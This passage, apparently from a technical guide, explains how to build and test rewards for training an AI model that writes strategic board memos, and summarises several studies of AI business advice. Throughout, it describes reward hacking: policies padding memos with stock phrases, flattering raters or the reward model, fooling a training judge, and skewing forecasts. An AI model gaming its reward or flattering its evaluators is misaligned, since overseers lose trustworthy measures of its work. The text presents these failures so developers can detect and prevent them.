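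Others in the discussion answered that the model may only have to do about as well as human researchers at raising important points. That is a fair standard for an adviser, and a developer can partly test whether a model meets it. It could give the model and several human advisers the same past case, with only the information the company had at the time, and count how many of the considerations that later proved important each one raised. The model must not have learned the outcome in training. The count would miss considerations that nobody has recognized yet and dangers that by luck never led to an accident.

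## Combining the signals and testing the result

A developer can grade each part of the board memo with the signal that suits it and combine the grades into one reward, since no available signal can grade the whole memo. The combined reward will still have weaknesses that training can exploit, so the developer also needs tests that are not used in training.

### Matching each part of the memo to a signal

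| Part of the memo | Signal | Wait for a grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as test results and contract terms | A program or grader with the documents | Minutes | The memo may use true but unimportant facts |
| Predictions, such as when the rival will release | Brier score once the event resolves | Weeks or months | Nobody can score forecasts for the option the board rejects |
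| Coverage and reasoning | Rubric with a strong LLM judge | Minutes | Stock phrases can earn credit |
| Weighing of aims | The client's stated priorities, or expert ratings | Days | Experts may share a bias |

The facts are easiest to check if the memo has to list its main figures and their sources in a fixed format. A program can then compare the figures with the documents.

The predictions can come from separate forecasting questions instead of the memos. The developer can train the policy on thousands of questions whose outcomes are already known, and mix these with the memo prompts. Mixing math and chat prompts preserved most of the gains from each, though nobody has shown the same for forecasts and memos.

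The client can state in the prompt how it weighs its aims. If the directors say that a serious incident would be five times as bad as a three-month delay, a grader can check whether the recommendation follows from that ratio and the memo's probabilities. Experts then only have to judge what the client can't supply, such as whether the memo correctly describes how a delay would affect the company.

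A small trial run is worthwhile before the full one. In *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026) warns that some faults in a reward appear only once training starts, and recommends doing short runs and watching closely how the model's behavior changes. He leads applied research at Prime Intellect, which sells training tools.

### Putting the rewards on one scale

The standard way to combine rewards, which *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) sets out, is a weighted sum:

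total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_n r_n

Here r is the reward from each signal and w is its weight. GRPO then compares each memo's total with the others in its group. A signal's influence depends on both its weight and how much its reward varies from memo to memo.

Suppose the policy writes four memos, in which it puts the chance that the rival releases within three months at 70, 60, 50 and 40 percent, and the rival does release in that time. The forecast reward is the negative Brier score. The last signal is the score from a reward model trained on expert ratings, and every weight is 1.

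| Memo | Facts | Forecast | Rubric | Reward model | Plain sum | Sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.00 | −0.09 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 2.01 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary | 0.90 | −0.16 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 2.34 | 15.3 |
| Padded | 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 1.6 | 3.05 | 16.1 |
| Flattering | 0.80 | −0.36 | 0.60 | 2.6 | 3.64 | 13.0 |

The plain sum ranks the memos in the same order as the reward model, so the flattering memo comes first despite having the worst forecast and the lowest rubric score. The reward model's scores differ by up to 2.2 points across the memos, while no other signal's scores differ by more than 0.3.

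To correct this, the developer can divide each signal by its typical spread, measured once over many cases. The last column uses a spread of 0.1 for each of the first three signals and 1 for the reward model, and the careful memo now scores highest.

But the padded memo is only 0.4 points behind. If a few stock sentences raise its rubric score from 0.90 to 1.00, its total rises to 17.1 and it ranks first. A model can learn to write such sentences much more easily than it can learn to forecast accurately, so most of the later gains in reward may come from the rubric even though all four signals count equally. The developer could stop giving credit for rubric scores above 0.80. The padded memo could then total at most 15.1, but a memo that deserved a higher rubric score would get no credit for it either.

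Differences in scale between rewards have also caused problems in real training. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes training a model on two rewards that need no answer key, one from a vote among the model's own answers and one from its confidence. When the researchers added the rewards before normalizing them, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much influence on the updates as the vote, and the model's accuracy suffered.

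*GDPO* (2026) identifies a related fault in GRPO. Suppose one memo in a pair passes a single check and the other passes none. In another pair, one memo passes two checks and the other passes none. GRPO gives the better memo an advantage of 1 in both cases, so the second check earns nothing. The proposed method, also called GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group before adding them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, which for two rewards is

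A_i = w₁ × (r₁ᵢ − mean₁) / std₁ + w₂ × (r₂ᵢ − mean₂) / std₂

The better memo now gets an advantage of 1 for passing one check and 2 for passing both. GDPO then normalizes the advantages over the whole batch of prompts to keep them in a stable range.

This method works well for the facts and the rubric but poorly for forecasts, because dividing the Brier score by its standard deviation within each group makes forecasters overconfident. A developer should instead divide the forecast reward by a fixed number, and should also leave out GRPO's own division.

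Expert ratings can also distort the forecasts. Suppose raters like memos that sound sure of the rival's release, and their ratings add b points to the reward for each unit of stated probability p. If the true chance is q, the average reward is highest when

p = q + b/2

If b = 0.2 and the true chance is 60 percent, the policy learns to forecast 70 percent. Training the forecasts on separate prompts, where nobody rates the text, avoids this error.

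### Keeping a signal out of the reward

An LLM judge's score, like an expert's rating, mixes quality with bias and noise. Training can raise the score by increasing either the quality or the bias, and Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which. A second signal helps if it has different biases and the policy never trains on it.

How much the evaluation needs to differ from the training reward depends on the fault it is meant to detect. A stronger judge with the same rubric, like the panel Mahmoud and colleagues used, can expose the training judge's errors but not flaws in the rubric.

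| Signal kept out of training | What it means if the signal doesn't improve |
|---|---|
| A stronger judge with the same rubric | The policy may be fooling the training judge |
| Judges without the rubric | The rubric may reward the wrong things |
| Outcomes of new forecasts | The memos may sound better informed without being so |
| Experts with a different background | The policy may be flattering the first group of experts |

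Expert comparisons of whole memos are a good choice to hold back from training and use as a test. They cost too much to supply most of the training reward, and they cover the recommendation, which the other signals mostly miss. The test should also include cases unlike those in training. Yang and colleagues measured reward hacking on such cases because a policy can learn to score well with a judge on familiar questions without improving on others.

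A held-out signal loses its value if the developer keeps using it to choose between versions of the model. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, but their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 points. On average, the highest score will be almost 4 points above the versions' true level. The developer should therefore keep a last set of cases that nobody uses until the final version is ready.

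### Backtests on past decisions

A backtest gives the adviser an old decision as it looked at the time.

1. The developer picks past decisions with well-documented results.
2. Researchers collect the documents that the company had before it decided and remove anything written later.
3. The adviser writes a memo from this file, with no access to the web.
4. Graders score its forecasts against what happened and check whether it raised the problems that later proved important.

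The graders shouldn't reward agreement with a choice just because it turned out well, since the outcome may have been luck. The forecasts give firmer evidence, but telling a forecast of 0.6 from one of 0.7 took about 750 questions. Few companies have that many documented strategic decisions, so a developer would have to combine cases from many companies.

The greatest weakness of a backtest is that the model may already know the outcome. A model that has read hundreds of articles about a failed merger can warn against it without any skill. Removing names helps less with famous cases, since the model may recognize the case from the industry, year and figures. A developer can test for this by giving the model only the company's name and the date. If the model still forecasts the result well, it probably remembers the case. The developer can also change a decisive fact in the file, such as the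 price of the merger, and see whether the recommendation changes.

Using only decisions made after the model's knowledge cutoff is safer, but few of them will have results yet. Another option is to use a model trained only on old text, such as one of the Ranke-4B models, which Felin mentions in the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published. A team at the University of Zurich made these models, with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. But backtesting a small historical model would reveal little about a modern adviser, which has learned from far more text and been trained differently.

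Hindsight can also affect which documents go into the file. Someone who knows that a product failed may pick out an early complaint that managers had no reason to notice among a thousand others. It is safer to give the adviser everything the board received, including the irrelevant parts, because finding what matters is part of the job.

### Blind comparison with human advisers

Even a good backtest result doesn't show whether the AI gives better advice than the people a board would otherwise ask. To find out, the developer can give the AI and experienced human advisers the same new cases and documents. An editor then puts all the memos into the same format and length, and experts who don't know who wrote each memo choose the one they would rather act on.

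The number of cases matters more than the number of experts per case. If experts truly prefer the AI's memo 60 percent of the time, a tester needs about 190 independent cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference. Having ten experts rate the same pair of memos makes the verdict on that pair more reliable, but the pair still counts as only one case.

The human memos also need to be good. Advisers who get two hours and a small fee may write worse memos than they would for a client, and the AI would then win too easily. The developer should also compare the trained model with the same model before training, since a win over human advisers may come entirely from skill it already had.

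These comparisons measure preference, so they share the weaknesses of expert ratings. Checking the forecasts in both sets of memos against what later happened would add some evidence about accuracy.

### What studies of AI advice have found

A randomized trial avoids the problem of preference by measuring what happens to people who receive the advice. Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran one with 640 small-business owners in Kenya (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). Half could ask a GPT-4 business adviser questions over WhatsApp and get three to five suggestions in reply. The other half received a standard business guide. The team then surveyed the owners about revenue and profit four times over two months.

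| Owners | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Below-median performance before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Above-median performance before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |

The trial found no clear average effect. Compared with similar owners who got the guide, owners who had been doing badly saw revenue and profit fall by nearly 10 percent, while those who had been doing well saw them rise by about 15 percent. The gain is less certain because its interval includes zero. The team had planned this split in advance, which makes the pattern more credible than one found afterward.

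The reason for the split is less certain. In the 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought that weaker owners had asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead reports that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the researchers explain that weaker owners tended to follow generic tips such as cutting prices or buying advertising, while stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One of the stronger owners, who ran a car wash, started selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

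If this explanation is right, a grader who read only the advice would have scored both groups' advice about equally and missed the harm. A developer should therefore also test what readers do with a memo, and report results separately for experienced and inexperienced readers. Leaving out generic suggestions that don't fit the case might help weaker readers most.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the trial can't show what current models would do. A board also differs greatly from the owner of a year-old food stall, and the method is hard to apply to boards because it needs many participants. Judging by the width of the interval, even a trial with 640 owners could reliably detect only average effects of about 0.16 standard deviations or more. A company could run a similar trial with its branch managers, but not with one board.

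In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had language models and human experts choose the more promising business model in each pair, and compared their choices. They used 60 business models written by AI and 60 from a competition.

A single model's verdict often depended on which plan came first. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* reports that models chose the same plan in both orders between 29.9 and 80.9 percent of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. Random choice would pick the same plan half the time, so the lowest figure means that the model mainly chose by position. Combining verdicts from many models, prompts and assigned roles produced rankings with a correlation of about 0.67 with the experts' rankings. The models were early ones, such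 as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, and newer models may be steadier, but the larger limitation is that the experts could be wrong too.

In the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) compared forecasts with real results. They had language models compare pairs of projects, drawn from 30 American technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and predict which in each pair would raise more. They also tested 346 managers and three investors with MBA training. The models and the people worked from the same anonymous summaries, and the team registered the predictions publicly before the results came in, so no model could have learned the results beforehand.

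The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the funds raised. The three investors' rankings had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking had one of 0.19. Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's lowered the correlation to 0.67.

Gemini's lead over the best investor is uncertain. A gap that large could arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, and Gemini was the best of about 20 models, so some of its score was probably luck. In a second sample of 26 projects, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, though Gemini and the GPT-5 models remained among the strongest.

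The choice of measure matters too. The five projects that the managers ranked highest raised 85 percent as much as the actual top five, compared with 50 percent for the best investor's picks. The managers ordered the weaker projects badly but found the big successes. A developer testing a strategic adviser should likewise check how well it does on the few decisions that matter most, because an average over all decisions can hide its performance on those few.

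Csaszar and colleagues also compared each model's accuracy with its scores on other tests. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, accounted for 32 percent of the variation in accuracy among 19 models, while scores on a coding test accounted for 9 percent. The result is weak because the sample is small, but it gives little support to the idea that models with better coding skills have better strategic judgment. Humanity's Last Exam also has an answer key, so the finding doesn't show that checkable tasks in general are a poor guide to strategic judgment.

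Predicting which product will attract backers within weeks is only a small part of strategy. In the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, Csaszar cautions that the experiment covered one setting and doesn't amount to a "chess moment" for strategy. Nobody in the tournament had to propose a plan, respond to a rival or choose between aims. All three are central to public policy and the governance of AI, so an AI model that advises governments needs tests built from government decisions.

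### When the score improves but the judgment doesn't

Progress on other tests can be misleading. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on a business-school teaching simulation. Over eight rounds, the player divides a research budget between an established technology and a new one. The score combines total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue at the end. The researchers disguised the simulation to make models less likely to recognize it.

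Scores rose from the early GPT models to the models of early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, and several models beat the average of 249 MBA students. But later and generally stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the students. They earned high profits from the established technology but invested too little in the new one.

This doesn't prove that the later models had worse judgment. The result depends on how much the score rewards growth, and a company that needed cash might prefer their choices. It does show that a model can improve on math, science and code while its score on a strategy exercise falls. Several signs suggest that training has had a similar effect on an adviser:

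- The training reward keeps rising while a held-out signal stalls or falls.
- The training judge accepts a growing share of criteria that a stronger judge rejects. Yang and colleagues call this share the overclaim fraction.
- The recommendation changes when someone reverses the order of the options, but stays the same when the risk of an incident rises from 1 to 30 percent.
- Results improve on well-known old cases but not on decisions made after the model's knowledge cutoff.
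- Experts stop preferring the trained model's memos once an editor has cut them to the same length as the others.

Any of these can have an innocent cause. For example, a held-out score may stall because the test is too easy or the panel is too small to detect a modest gain. The developer should read memos from before and after the change to see what the policy now does differently. Brown finds that LLM judges are often good at recognizing reward hacking in finished work, even though telling a model not to reward hack may not prevent it. If the new behavior earns reward without helping the board, the developer can return to an earlier version of the policy and correct the reward before training again.
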